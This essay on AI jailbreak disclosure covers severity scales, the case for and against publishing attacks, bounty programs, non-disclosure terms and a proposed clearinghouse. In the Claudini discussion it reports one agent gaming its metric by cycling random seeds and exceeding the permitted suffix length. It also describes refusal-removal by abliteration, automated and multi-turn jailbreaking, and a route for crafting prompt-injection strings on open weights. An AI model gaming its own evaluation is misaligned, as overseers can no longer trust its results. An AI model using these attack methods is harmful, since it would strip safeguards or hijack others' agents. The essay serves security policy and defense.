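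A jailbreak that unlocked all of Fable 5's hacking ability would have offered much less uplift in September 2026 than in June. On ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit known browser flaws, Mythos 5 scored about 54 points above GLM-5.2 but only 24 above GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3. Johnson (2026) reports a similar improvement among cheaper models in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*. In February, the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's main safety association, had warned in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that capabilities then considered advanced might later become commonplace.

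Uplift is a sound basis for deciding whether to fix a jailbreak or withdraw a model, since neither step can take away what attackers can get elsewhere. But it is a poor measure of the danger to a hospital or a power company. A series of CJS-0 ratings could mean that safeguards are working well, or that free models have become so capable that attackers gain nothing by jailbreaking a closed one.

The choice of baseline can also create a circular argument. If two closed services both help with the same attack, each company could cite the other and score its own problem at 0, although attackers would lose the ability if both fixed it. If a model that anyone can jailbreak for under $300 counts as an existing tool, one company's weak safeguards could also excuse another's. Open-weight models are a firmer baseline because nobody can withdraw them. Kimi K2.7 is therefore better evidence for Anthropic's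 case than GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's own older models.

Even an open-weight model is a fair baseline only for tasks people have tested it on. Kimi K2.7 succeeded with the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, but that does not show that it could match an unrestricted Fable 5 on harder ones.

### Who assigns the score

A model's developer has an interest in how serious its jailbreaks appear. Anthropic proposed its scale immediately after a dispute in which it argued that other models could do the same thing, and under the scale, that argument is enough to rate a jailbreak CJS-0. The rule against lowering a level offers limited protection, because the developer could also assign the four scores that determine the level.

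The scale would have focused the dispute in June on whether other tools could do the same things, which a third party with access to the models and the technique could test. It would not have settled the dispute, because Anthropic would presumably have scored the capability gain at 0, and officials who thought the bypass threatened national security would not have.

CNAS would give that job to the government. It proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on models from across the industry and judge its severity. Two of CNAS's four criteria, universality and diffusion, resemble Anthropic's breadth and discoverability. A third, "unlocks", measures how dangerous the resulting content is. The fourth, "depth", has no equivalent on Anthropic's scale and measures whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a longer conversation or an extended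 task by an AI agent. Government scoring would remove the developer's conflict of interest, but outsiders could check the results only if the agencies published some of their evidence, which the government did not do in June.

The bug-bounty program 0DIN gives higher scores to jailbreaks that work against more companies and models. In its *Jailbreak Evaluation*, up to 4 of 10 points depend on the share of tested companies and models that a technique works against, and the rest depend on how many subjects it covers and how dangerous the outputs are. Anthropic's scale instead depends on whether attackers could get the same help without the technique. 0DIN's formula is more useful for finding industry-wide weaknesses, while Anthropic's scale is more useful for deciding how urgently one company needs to act.

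None of these scales fully accounts for what a jailbroken model is connected to. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. CVSS, which scores software vulnerabilities, had a similar problem, and the US government's cybersecurity agency recently stopped using its scores to set repair deadlines for federal agencies. Resilient Cyber also wants a neutral body to maintain any jailbreak scale and favors a project run by OWASP, a software security organization. Resilient Cyber's writer is a founding member of that project.

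So far, developers have kept most of the control. Gleave reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that even well-connected testers find that companies dispute the severity of their reports and decide alone when to update safeguards. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exploring an industry standards body modeled on the one that oversees US brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum has since proposed its own CVSS-style rating, which covers capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. A shared rating would make developers' scores easier to compare, but the scorers would still not be independent, because the forum's members are AI developers.

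## The arguments for and against publishing attack methods

On Anthropic's draft scale, a jailbreak becomes more serious once somebody publishes the technique, because more attackers can then use it. But developers can also learn from the publication what to fix, and other researchers can use the attack to test defenses. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out what determines which effect is larger. They wrote after an earlier dispute over OpenAI's 2019 decision to delay releasing the full weights of its text generator GPT-2.

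### When publication helps defenders

Publishing an attack method gives the most help to attackers who are skilled enough to use it but not to discover it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone. The size of this group depends on what the researchers release. An idea mainly helps experts who had nearly reached it themselves, while working code helps people who could not have written it from the paper.

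Defenders gain if they did not already know about the problem, if a fix exists, and if the fix reaches the systems at risk.

Suppose 100 people want to misuse a jailbreak. Ten would discover it on their own, another 30 could use it after reading a paper, and the other 60 would need a finished tool. Without publication or a fix, 10 attackers can use it. If a paper leads to a fix on 95% of vulnerable systems, 40 attackers can use it, but only on the remaining 5%, which is roughly as bad as two attackers who can use it on every system. If no fix is possible, the paper raises the number of attackers from 10 to 40, and a finished tool raises it to 100.

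When a fix exists, telling the developer privately would work even better than publishing, because only the original ten attackers would know the method. So publishing a fixable flaw is justified on security grounds only if the developer ignores private reports or if a private report would not reach some defenders.

The case for publishing software flaws is usually strong because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Flaws in locks can be harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks by hand. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

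Shevlane and Dafoe expected the problems exposed by much AI research to be hard to fix, like flaws in locks, because AI misuse often exploits social habits. In one of their examples, criminals used AI to fake a chief executive's voice on the phone. No software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but attackers can train their models to evade it, and using it might mean monitoring ordinary calls. They also thought that the large technology companies that often have to build defenses were well placed to make the same discoveries themselves, so they would learn less from publication.

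In "The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing does in software security. They did not weigh other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress and public scrutiny of AI labs, so a researcher could accept their conclusion and still publish.

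A jailbreak exploits a weakness in a model rather than a social habit, so their main reason does not apply directly. For a closed service, jailbreaks can be much like software flaws. OpenAI and Google, for example, changed their interfaces before Carlini and colleagues published the attack that extracted part of a model's weights. For a model that people have already downloaded, a jailbreak is more like the master key, because a fix has to reach every copy and an attacker can decline to install it.

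### Whether attackers already know

Researchers who publish attacks often argue that attackers would have had them anyway. Zou and colleagues argued in 2023 that any dedicated team would eventually have found GCG, because its techniques were simple to implement and resembled earlier published ones. They considered the immediate harm small but expected the risk to grow as people gave language models more autonomy. Arditi and colleagues reasoned similarly about the refusal direction in 2024. People already knew that fine-tuning could remove a model's refusals, so Arditi and colleagues thought their cheaper method made this slightly easier but did not substantially change the risk of releasing weights.

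The argument is strong for prompts. Ackles and Whitson (2026) report in *Blind Compliance* that hobbyists are among the leading producers and distributors of jailbreaks. A Reddit forum devoted to jailbreaking Claude gets 37,000 visitors a week, and the developer of one popular jailbreak for older Claude models has already made another for Claude Opus 5.5. An academic who withholds a similar prompt keeps very little from this community. But people who are good at writing prompts might not have discovered how to edit a refusal direction out of a model's weights.

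Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging this argument by the most capable attackers, because many people cannot reproduce a paper's discovery even if a government's hackers can. They also reject the common excuses that somebody else will soon publish the same result and that a paper adds only a little to what is already public. If every researcher reasons this way, the whole field publishes everything, so they suggest researchers ask what decision they would want the entire field to make.

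That rule would exclude much of Arditi and colleagues' defense and may be too strict, because withholding a minor variation on a public method protects nobody. But small steps can add up. Fine-tuning a large model required training examples and some skill. Abliteration required only sets of harmful and harmless requests and no further training, and automated tools later removed most of the remaining work.

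*Claudini* includes a rare test of how much published work helps AI agents design new white-box attacks. Some agents received the code and results of 33 existing attacks, while others received only GCG. The researchers measured the loss of each agent's best attack on a small Qwen model, where lower is better. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, the best loss was 2.12 with only GCG and 0.12 with the full library. With GPT-5.5, it was 6.03 with only GCG and 1.06 with the full library.

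The agents that started with only GCG also had internet access, and Claude found another published method online. So a collection of working code seems to have helped much more than papers scattered across the web, although nobody had told the agents to look for papers.

The *Claudini* team released its attacks and evaluation code, arguing that the weaknesses exist whether or not anyone publishes them and that keeping quiet about them helps only attackers who would find them anyway. Its own experiment complicates this argument, because an attacker who could have found one method alone may do considerably better with access to everyone else's methods.

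### Testing defenses and informing the public

A better argument for publishing attacks is that defenses often look good until someone attacks them properly. In September, *LLM Security Tool Blocks 85% of Abliteration Attacks* (Voss, 2026) described the decoy defense by Muhamed and colleagues. That defense nearly stopped basic abliteration but usually failed against a persistent attacker. The researchers also used Heretic, a free tool that automates abliteration, to help measure how well the defense works.

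The *Claudini* agents attacked a Meta model with 70 billion parameters that had been trained to resist prompt injection. The best existing method, even after automated tuning, succeeded on 82% of the test cases, while the best new methods succeeded on all of them. The team wants every new defense tested against automated attacks of this kind before anyone believes it is robust.

This shows only that defenders need attacks. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that researchers can restrict some tools to the scientific community, but it is hard to decide who belongs to it. A closed group would probably include the large AI companies and well-known universities, and could easily leave out independent researchers and the small companies that build products on open models.

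Published attacks can also inform people who don't read technical papers. The law firm Akerman describes a Financial Times investigation in which a journalist used Heretic to remove the safeguards of Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The modified model calculated lethal doses of biological agents and produced functional malware. Akerman used the example to advise organizations on which of their AI systems were affected. In August, the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reported for a general audience that researchers had defeated the safeguards of all 21 open-weight models they tested.

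Demonstrations like these are probably more persuasive to lawmakers than a table of attack success rates. But Shevlane and Dafoe note that sounding the alarm is redundant when defenders already know about a problem, and by the end of 2023 researchers had shown that safety training was cheap to undo. Researchers can also give a warning without making a tool public. OpenAI, for example, reported what its maliciously fine-tuned version of gpt-oss could do without releasing that version or the details of its training.

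### Attacks that require the weights

Many papers on white-box attacks argue that the harm is limited because an attacker needs the model's weights. One example is *Leveraging Association Context Retrieval in Knowledge Editing to Build White-Box Attacks* (Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues, August 2026). Knowledge editing changes a fact stored in a model, such as the sport an athlete plays, and the paper adapts this technique to make models comply with whole categories of harmful requests.

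Another AI model scored each answer from 0 to 4, where 0 is nonsense, 1 is a refusal and 4 is a detailed harmful answer. On Llama-3-8B, the best version of the attack raised the average score from 1.03 to 3.19, while standard removal of the refusal direction raised it to 2.72. The attack lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by only 0.05 percentage points, compared with 3.79 for standard removal.

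On similar requests not used for the edit, though, the new attack averaged about 2.3 and Heretic about 2.5. On a newer Qwen model, the best average on the requests used for the edit was 2.16. These averages exclude nonsensical answers, which made up 35% of the answers in that Qwen test. The new attack seems to damage Llama less than abliteration, but it gives an attacker little additional help with harmful requests.

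Maksimov and colleagues write that the attack requires direct access to the weights, which "substantially limits" how far it applies to real production systems. This is correct for closed models, and even someone who stole the weights could already use fine-tuning or abliteration.

An attacker only has to download the weights of an open-weight model, so the harm depends on what the model can do. The three models in the study date from 2022 to 2025, and the largest has 30 billion parameters, so modified copies are probably not very dangerous by current standards. The same argument would be much less convincing in a paper about GLM-5.3, which can complete exploits for browser flaws.

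*Claudini* also cites the need for weights as a reason to expect little serious misuse. This is reasonable for ordinary jailbreaks, since someone with the weights has easier ways to remove refusals than searching for a suffix. It is less reassuring for prompt injection, where the attacker targets someone else's system. If a company builds an email assistant on an open-weight model, an attacker cannot change the company's copy but can download the same model, use its weights to search for a string that works on it, and email that string to the company. The attack could fail if the company has fine-tuned its copy or filters incoming messages.

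### Methods that outlast the models they came from

Specific attacks are often useful only briefly. Strings that researchers found with GCG-style searches on a small open model barely worked on the leading closed models of 2025, and an operator can block a known string. A method stays useful longer because people can apply it to each new model.

The refusal direction is the clearest case. Two years after Arditi and colleagues described it, the same kind of edit they had used removed nearly all of GLM-5.3's refusals, although the model is more than ten times as large as any they had tested.

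The method also works on AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Wang (2026), in *Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents*, tested it in December on four families of open-weight models. The models refused 29% to 85% of the harmful tasks in a standard test for agents before modification, and 0% to 3% afterward. A modified gpt-oss-120b completed up to 73% of the harmful tasks. The modified models largely kept their general knowledge and ability to use tools. These were benchmark tasks, not real crimes, but completing them is closer to what a criminal might want than a written answer is.

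Arditi and colleagues' decision to publish was reasonable given the models of 2024, and even now abliteration may help attackers less than these figures suggest. Anthropic's researchers got past GLM-5.3's refusals in most runs without editing the model, and attackers could also have used fine-tuning. Without the 2024 paper, they would still have had several ways to misuse GLM-5.3, though perhaps less convenient ones.

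Still, an ethics statement usually considers the models that exist when the researchers write it. If their method works on many kinds of model and gets no harder to use as models improve, they should also consider what it could do to more capable models several years from now. Not every method meets both conditions. Qwen3-30B resisted both knowledge editing and abliteration better than the older models in Maksimov and colleagues' study, and Young found no general trend in either direction.

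Attackers can use a newly published method immediately on every open-weight model that people have already downloaded, while defenders can apply what they learn mostly to future releases. Even that benefit is uncertain, because no defense in the tests of tampering and abliteration has so far both stopped a determined attacker and kept the model useful.

### From a paper to a free tool

Shevlane and Dafoe predicted that even a paper without code would often prompt others to build something easier to use. Abliteration followed this pattern. Arditi and colleagues published their paper in June 2024, several public tools had automated the edit by the end of 2025, and a subscription service was selling modified models by September 2026. The public radio station WYSU (2026) reported in May that removing an open model's safeguards used to take time and deep expertise but had recently become far more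 accessible and popular.

In the earlier example, this step extends the attack from the 30 people who can use a paper to the 60 who need a finished tool. The person who builds the tool may therefore do more to spread an attack than the scientists who discovered it.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic and calls an edited model "an answering machine", does not accept that such a model is harmful in itself. In an interview for NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), Weidmann compared AI to a search engine and said that criminals use models because models are tools. Weidmann also objected that very few companies decide what is acceptable, which creates "a stifling intellectual climate".

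The comparison with a search engine was more convincing when models only answered questions. A search engine finds existing pages, whereas a modified agent can carry out much of a task itself. Stokel-Walker found a modified GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face whose creators call it "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claim to have tested it on producing ransomware and programs that record what people type.

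Weidmann's point about who decides is harder to dismiss. Refusals block legitimate work, including research on jailbreaks, and users of a closed model have little say in where the limits are. NPR also heard that police might use modified models to simulate terrorist attacks. But these are mainly reasons to let people modify models for their own purposes, and they leave open whether a tool should make this effortless for everyone, including people who could not otherwise do it.

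Arditi now feels "a bit torn" about abliterated models. That is compatible with defending the 2024 paper, since publishing a discovery is different from distributing thousands of finished models, but it suggests that the difference matters more than it seemed to in 2024.

### What researchers release and what they withhold

Researchers can usually choose how much of an attack to publish. They can release an idea, code, working prompts, a tool or a modified model, and they have made different choices.

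| Work | Released | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, 2023 | GCG's method and code, after warning four companies | No essential part of the method |
| Arditi and colleagues, 2024 | The refusal-direction method and code | No essential part of the method |
| Wallace and colleagues, 2025 | Test results and a general account of the training | The fine-tuned models and training details |
| *Claudini*, 2026 | All the attacks the agents discovered, and evaluation code | No essential part of the method |
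| Maksimov and colleagues, 2026 | The method, and code for research and evaluation | Most of the harmful answers |
| Pliny the Liberator, July 2026 | The claim to have a universal jailbreak | The technique |

Maksimov and colleagues withheld only the harmful outputs, which keeps dangerous text out of circulation but does little to stop someone from repeating the attack. OpenAI withheld trained models, which attackers would find expensive to recreate.

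Some researchers withhold the prompts that worked. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) had an AI model attack Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 over conversations of up to ten rounds. Four of the 15 conversations produced a jailbreak, three of them in the first round. Owiredu-Ashley described the general approaches but withheld the exact wording, which could help attackers without adding much to the research. Other researchers can ask for the full material.

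This is a sensible compromise in principle, but the details are odd. According to the paper, the release includes the attacking model, which Owiredu-Ashley had fine-tuned to write such prompts, so anyone with the hardware to run it could generate new ones. Owiredu-Ashley also did not notify the three companies, because the approaches were already widely known. If the exact wording was useful enough to keep from attackers, it might have helped the companies too.

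Pliny the Liberator's decision to withhold a jailbreak technique is notable because this pseudonymous jailbreaker is known for publishing prompts that work on new models. If the technique works across many kinds of harmful request, withholding it would keep it from the many people who can paste a prompt but not write one. But outsiders cannot tell how universal an unpublished jailbreak is, or whether it works at all. Unless the developer or a trusted third party gets the details, the claim can worry the public without giving defenders anything to test.

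### Ethics statements

Most researchers know that their attacks could help criminals. *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviewed papers on 15 prototypes that use language models for hacking. The prototypes attack computer systems rather than jailbreak models, but the researchers who build them face a similar choice about publication. Papers on 13 of the 15 prototypes mentioned ethics, and 10 of the prototypes had public code. 60% of the papers argued that defenders need to prepare, which was the most common justification. Only one paper mentioned an ethics board.

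Happe and Cito noticed that some papers describe their own tool as powerful in the results and weak in the ethics section. One team reported that language models using its system completed attacks on five of ten simulated networks and partly succeeded on nine. In the ethics section, the team wrote that the system's small number of attack techniques limited the harm it could cause.

*Claudini* contains a milder version of this. Its abstract claims that the agents advance the state of the art, but its discussion of misuse says that the results are not a "step change" in jailbreak strength. Both can be true, since an attack can beat earlier ones without making much practical difference. But readers have reason to be wary when researchers measure the scientific contribution carefully and only estimate the danger.

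The papers also differed on whether to release code. One group withheld the detailed steps to give defenders time to act. Another argued that other researchers cannot reproduce or build on work they cannot see. Happe and Cito lean toward openness and think that generic hacking tools built on language models deserve the same treatment as traditional ones. They wrote or co-wrote three of the papers they reviewed, so they are not neutral. They recommend that researchers explain their motives, keep the ethics section consistent with the results and, where possible, tell defenders how to detect the attack. Only three of the reviewed papers gave specific advice on detection or fixes.

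### The value of another jailbreak paper

A paper is hard to justify if defenders learn nothing from it, even if it does little harm. Javier Rando, who works on AI security, argued in a 2025 essay, *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, that jailbreak research was becoming a contest for higher scores, like the ImageNet competition in image recognition. He wanted researchers to look for new kinds of vulnerability instead of variations on known ones.

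Much of the recent work falls short of this standard and gives developers little to act on. Some researchers still measure progress on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Owiredu-Ashley ran only one conversation for each combination of model and harmful request, and says the resulting percentages are not stable properties of the models.

Competing on scores may not identify the better attack. When the *Claudini* researchers used standard software to tune the settings of existing attacks, the best loss on their Qwen model fell to 1.70. Before tuning, one of the strongest attacks had scored 3.78. A new attack that beats older ones at their default settings may therefore succeed because of tuning rather than a new idea. The researchers want anyone who proposes an attack to give older methods the same tuning.

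After one of their agents ran out of real improvements, it began trying one random seed after another and exceeding the permitted suffix length. The reported loss fell sharply, but the attack did not get better on new requests.

Papers that each added only a minor variation were still valuable as a collection, because the agents made most of their progress by combining parts of published attacks. Whether this favors publication depends on who runs the agents, since defenders can use them to test a model before release and attackers can use them against it afterward. As agents improve, new minor variations from human researchers will matter less to both groups, because the agents will be able to produce them.

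## Where a jailbreak can be reported

A researcher who finds a serious jailbreak and does not want to publish it at once needs somewhere to report it. Software companies have had a standard procedure for handling reports of security flaws for decades, but AI companies offer an inconsistent mix of bounties, forms and email addresses. Several of the largest AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their bounty programs.

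### The procedure for software

In coordinated disclosure, the researcher reports a flaw privately to the company that makes the software, and the two agree on a time limit, typically no more than a few months. During that time the company writes a fix and sends it to users. A public notice follows, so that anyone who has not installed the fix knows to do so. The time limit gives the company a reason to hurry, because the details will come out whether or not it has finished.

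When Anthropic finds a flaw in other people's software, it aims to share details after 30 days if the flaw is rated critical or high and after 45 days otherwise, or once a patch is out. The exception is when it sees a compelling security reason not to share them.

A flaw in shared code can affect companies that the researcher who found it has never heard of. If 20 companies use the same faulty file-compression code, for example, the researcher can report it once to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has acted as a go-between since 1988. CERT/CC contacts the companies, coordinates their fixes and then publishes an advisory. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the nonprofit MATS, and Gleave want a similar body for AI. They point out that under this system no single company owns a flaw or can keep it secret indefinitely.

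### Why jailbreaks fit the procedure badly

Unlike a software patch, a defense against a jailbreak often just lowers its success rate. Suppose a technique works on 80% of harmful requests and a new classifier cuts this to 1%. The company could reasonably call that a fix, but an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts still has a 95% chance of at least one success. A promise to let the researcher publish "after the fix" therefore sets no clear date. A set deadline would solve that problem, but the technique might still partly work when the researcher publishes it.

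Google cites this difficulty as a reason to keep jailbreaks out of its bounty program. It says such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 supports them up to a point, since the classifier it trained during the suspension blocks nearly every use of the reported technique. Google is probably right that nobody will soon fix jailbreaks in general, but a company can still act on a single report.

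Google has also argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That is a good reason to ignore a jailbreak that makes a chatbot swear, but not to ignore one that produces instructions for a chemical weapon, because those could be used to harm other people.

Reporting is also harder when one technique works on many companies' models, as GCG suffixes did in 2023. Each company has to build its own defense, and the first to announce one may alert attackers to a method that still works elsewhere. Researchers who found flaws affecting several developers often asked Longpre, Zhu and colleagues where to report them, according to *FLARE-AI* (2026). The answer was usually several places, each with its own form. The team found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

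Developers have long recognized this problem. Anthropic's early statement *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* called for a process through which developers could tell each other about significant risks and ways to reduce them. The Frontier Model Forum has since arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use it.

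### What AI companies accept

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that make AI products. They found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws of any kind, and only 18% mentioned AI-specific problems. Of the 11 companies that mentioned jailbreaks, three accepted reports of them. Companies were much more willing to accept reports of model extraction, which threatens their own property, and nine of ten mentions put it in scope.

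Companies often explained their exclusions with reasons that applied to AI problems more broadly. Meta excluded issues that nobody could reproduce consistently, and OpenAI excluded some that it could not fix directly.

Some policies have changed since that study. The table shows the main routes in 2026. The entries for Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), and the publication terms for Anthropic's two bounty programs, come from Barton-Cooper and Gleave's August account.

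| Route | Jailbreaks it covers | Who can use it | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks for biological risks | Approved applicants | Non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI's public safety bounty | None, with rare exceptions | Outside researchers | No specific terms for jailbreaks |
| Anthropic's private bounty | Universal jailbreaks, mainly for weapons | Approved applicants | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
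| Anthropic's Fable 5 program | Cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | Allowed after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic |
| Anthropic's web form | Universal jailbreaks for biological threats | Anyone | No terms on its help page |
| Google's and Meta's bounties | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| SpaceXAI's safety email address | Any "model issues" | Anyone | No stated terms |

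In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems such as hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent. To qualify, the attack must work at least half the time. The bounty excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a specific remedy.

More dangerous jailbreaks go to OpenAI's private program. In its April terms, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first applicant to find one prompt that got answers to five biosafety questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the program permanent, extended it to GPT-5.6 and doubled the reward to $50,000.

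Anthropic first invited researchers to look for universal jailbreaks in August 2024. In a later round, it had them attack classifiers it had not yet deployed publicly, to find weaknesses before criminals could.

Anthropic has several other reporting routes, which can be confusing. The May 2026 rules for its ordinary bug bounty exclude jailbreaks but give an email address for reporting them. Its list of voluntary commitments gives a different address. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* also describes a form for universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats, and the help-center index, Anthropic's *Safeguards*, still lists it.

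The form weakens Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that people outside the bounty programs have nowhere safe to report a jailbreak involving biological or chemical weapons, because it gives them somewhere to send a biological jailbreak of Claude. But the form's help page includes no promise of a reply, and few people may know about the form. When Longpre and colleagues spoke to researchers who study AI flaws, many had not heard of Anthropic's or OpenAI's reporting routes.

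The Fable 5 program, which Anthropic launched after the model returned from suspension, is the most open. It pays nothing, but researchers don't have to sign an agreement and can report the same jailbreak to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, since the program for biological and chemical weapons, where the danger is at least as great, is still closed. Another explanation for the difference is that no software update can undo the harm from leaked weapon instructions. That would justify keeping the prompts and answers secret, but not hiding that a jailbreak existed or how long the company took to block it.

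Google encourages people to report jailbreaks outside its bounty, according to SecurityWeek. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the reporting tools in Google's products, they could mark an answer as unsafe or make a legal complaint, but had nowhere to describe the technique used to get the answer. SpaceXAI takes reports by email. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent it a universal jailbreak with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response.

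An understaffed inbox could explain that silence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest a legal motive, because a record of a warning could help someone suing the company for negligence. They have no direct evidence that this was SpaceXAI's reason. If that incentive is real, adding inboxes will not help much unless someone outside the company also records the reports.

### Non-disclosure agreements

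A company has a good reason to ask for silence while a dangerous jailbreak still works, but the private bounty programs restrict researchers much more than that. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Anthropic's, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote it, forbids participants from disclosing "even resolved" jailbreaks without express consent. Neither agreement sets a date after which researchers may disclose their findings, although Anthropic aims to disclose flaws in other companies' software within weeks.

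Anthropic's ordinary bug bounty falls somewhere in between. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and lets them report similar flaws to other companies. But researchers must wait for written confirmation before telling anyone about a flaw in Anthropic's own systems, and the company sets no deadline for giving it.

If a prompt works on both ChatGPT and Claude, the stricter agreements may leave it unclear whether a researcher who has reported it to one company can tell the other. The public also can't find out how often safeguards fail or how quickly companies repair them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty. She sees no reason for researchers to accept such terms to point out a company's faults, perhaps without pay. In OpenAI's April round, the second person to find a universal jailbreak was not guaranteed payment.

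Some researchers refuse to sign confidentiality agreements and instead post their jailbreaks on social media, where attackers can use them before the company fixes them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower agreement that would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Researchers could also inform governments and other affected companies at any time. Both Barton-Cooper and Gleave find jailbreaks and would benefit from this change, but it still seems right because it protects the details an attacker needs without hiding the company's record.

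### Legal risk and safe harbor

Testing a jailbreak usually breaks the company's usage policy, so a researcher who reports one also admits to a violation. Some companies offer a safe harbor, which is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's rules. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbor in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws and 18% of those that did not.

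These promises may not cover jailbreaks. Anthropic's applies to people who look for and report vulnerabilities under its bug bounty policy, but that policy excludes jailbreaks. A researcher who emails a jailbreak to the address in the same document can't be sure of protection. Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. The promise also covers only legal action, so it does not clearly stop the company from closing the researcher's account.

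Another software rule that is hard to apply to jailbreaks is Anthropic's requirement that researchers exploit a flaw no further than they need to prove it exists. One example may prove that a website leaks data, but to show that a jailbreak is universal, a researcher has to get the model to answer many different harmful requests. A useful safe harbor would have to specify how many answers researchers may collect and what they should do with them.

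In 2024, Longpre and others proposed that AI developers protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits and account suspensions. Their 2025 proposals added standard reports and a way to share them among affected companies. A criminal could abuse these protections by claiming to be a researcher after getting caught. Requiring researchers to report promptly and not demand payment, as Anthropic already does for software, would make that excuse harder to use.

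In many places it is a crime even to possess child sexual abuse material, including some that AI generates. A researcher who saves such output as evidence can therefore be at legal risk, and a company's promise does not make the material legal. Only one of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared included guidance on this.

### Sending one report to many companies

That comparison covered 12 systems from AI companies, security agencies and incident databases. Three let reporters stay anonymous, and eight coordinated with other organizations. Their forms had 7 to 53 fields. Short forms are easier to complete, but developers told the researchers that they need details such as the exact model version and whether the user reached the model through a website or another company's product.

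Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organizations. Users first answer three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, could be used maliciously, or involves child sexual abuse material. If they answer yes to the last question, the tool gives advice on contacting the proper authorities instead of taking a normal report. Otherwise, their answers determine which questions come next, and only six fields are compulsory.

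FLARE-AI then produces a report in a standard format that other organizations' software can read, and suggests recipients from a list of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. The reporter chooses among them or downloads the file. FLARE-AI's partners include CERT/CC and Hugging Face. By default it keeps no copy of the report, and reporters don't have to give their names.

FLARE-AI spares people from filling in many forms, but each recipient still decides how serious a report is, and none has to reply or fix anything. FLARE-AI doesn't set a publication date, although CERT/CC can coordinate one for the reports it handles. There are no results yet on whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes.

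Sending a working jailbreak to many organizations increases the risk that it will leak. If each of 30 recipients had an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 26%. A careful reporter might send the full prompt only to the affected developers and a general description to everyone else.

### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a permanent clearinghouse to make some of the decisions that FLARE-AI leaves open. Users and outside researchers could report jailbreaks to it year-round after an identity check. The clearinghouse would grade each jailbreak on a common scale, with help from specialists who can tell whether a dangerous-looking answer is correct. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time.

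The developers would have limited time to respond, and the clearinghouse could help them share data for training classifiers. Afterward, the researcher could publish with credit and receive a bounty funded by the participating developers. The clearinghouse would also publish figures on how many jailbreaks affected each model, how serious they were and how long the fixes took.

Those figures could be the most useful part, since nobody outside the companies can currently make the comparison. But the developers would pay for the bounties and help write the grading scale, so the clearinghouse would not be fully independent of them. CNAS's proposal to have government agencies grade jailbreaks avoids that conflict of interest. Under either proposal, it would be hard to compel a developer to take part.

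CERT/CC can put pressure on a slow software company because the company knows the vulnerability will be published. A jailbreak clearinghouse could hardly publish a working method for getting weapon instructions because a developer had missed a deadline. It could instead announce that a named company had left a severe jailbreak unfixed for 90 days, without describing the technique. This would embarrass the company and give attackers relatively little help.

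Mozilla's bounty program, 0DIN, is already a private version of part of this system. It collects jailbreaks that affect many companies' models. During the Fable 5 suspension, 0DIN wrote that it already had 11 jailbreaks for that model. The number is a poor measure of how dangerous they were, but it suggests that a collection of old techniques can quickly reveal weaknesses in a new model.

### Publishing results without the attacks

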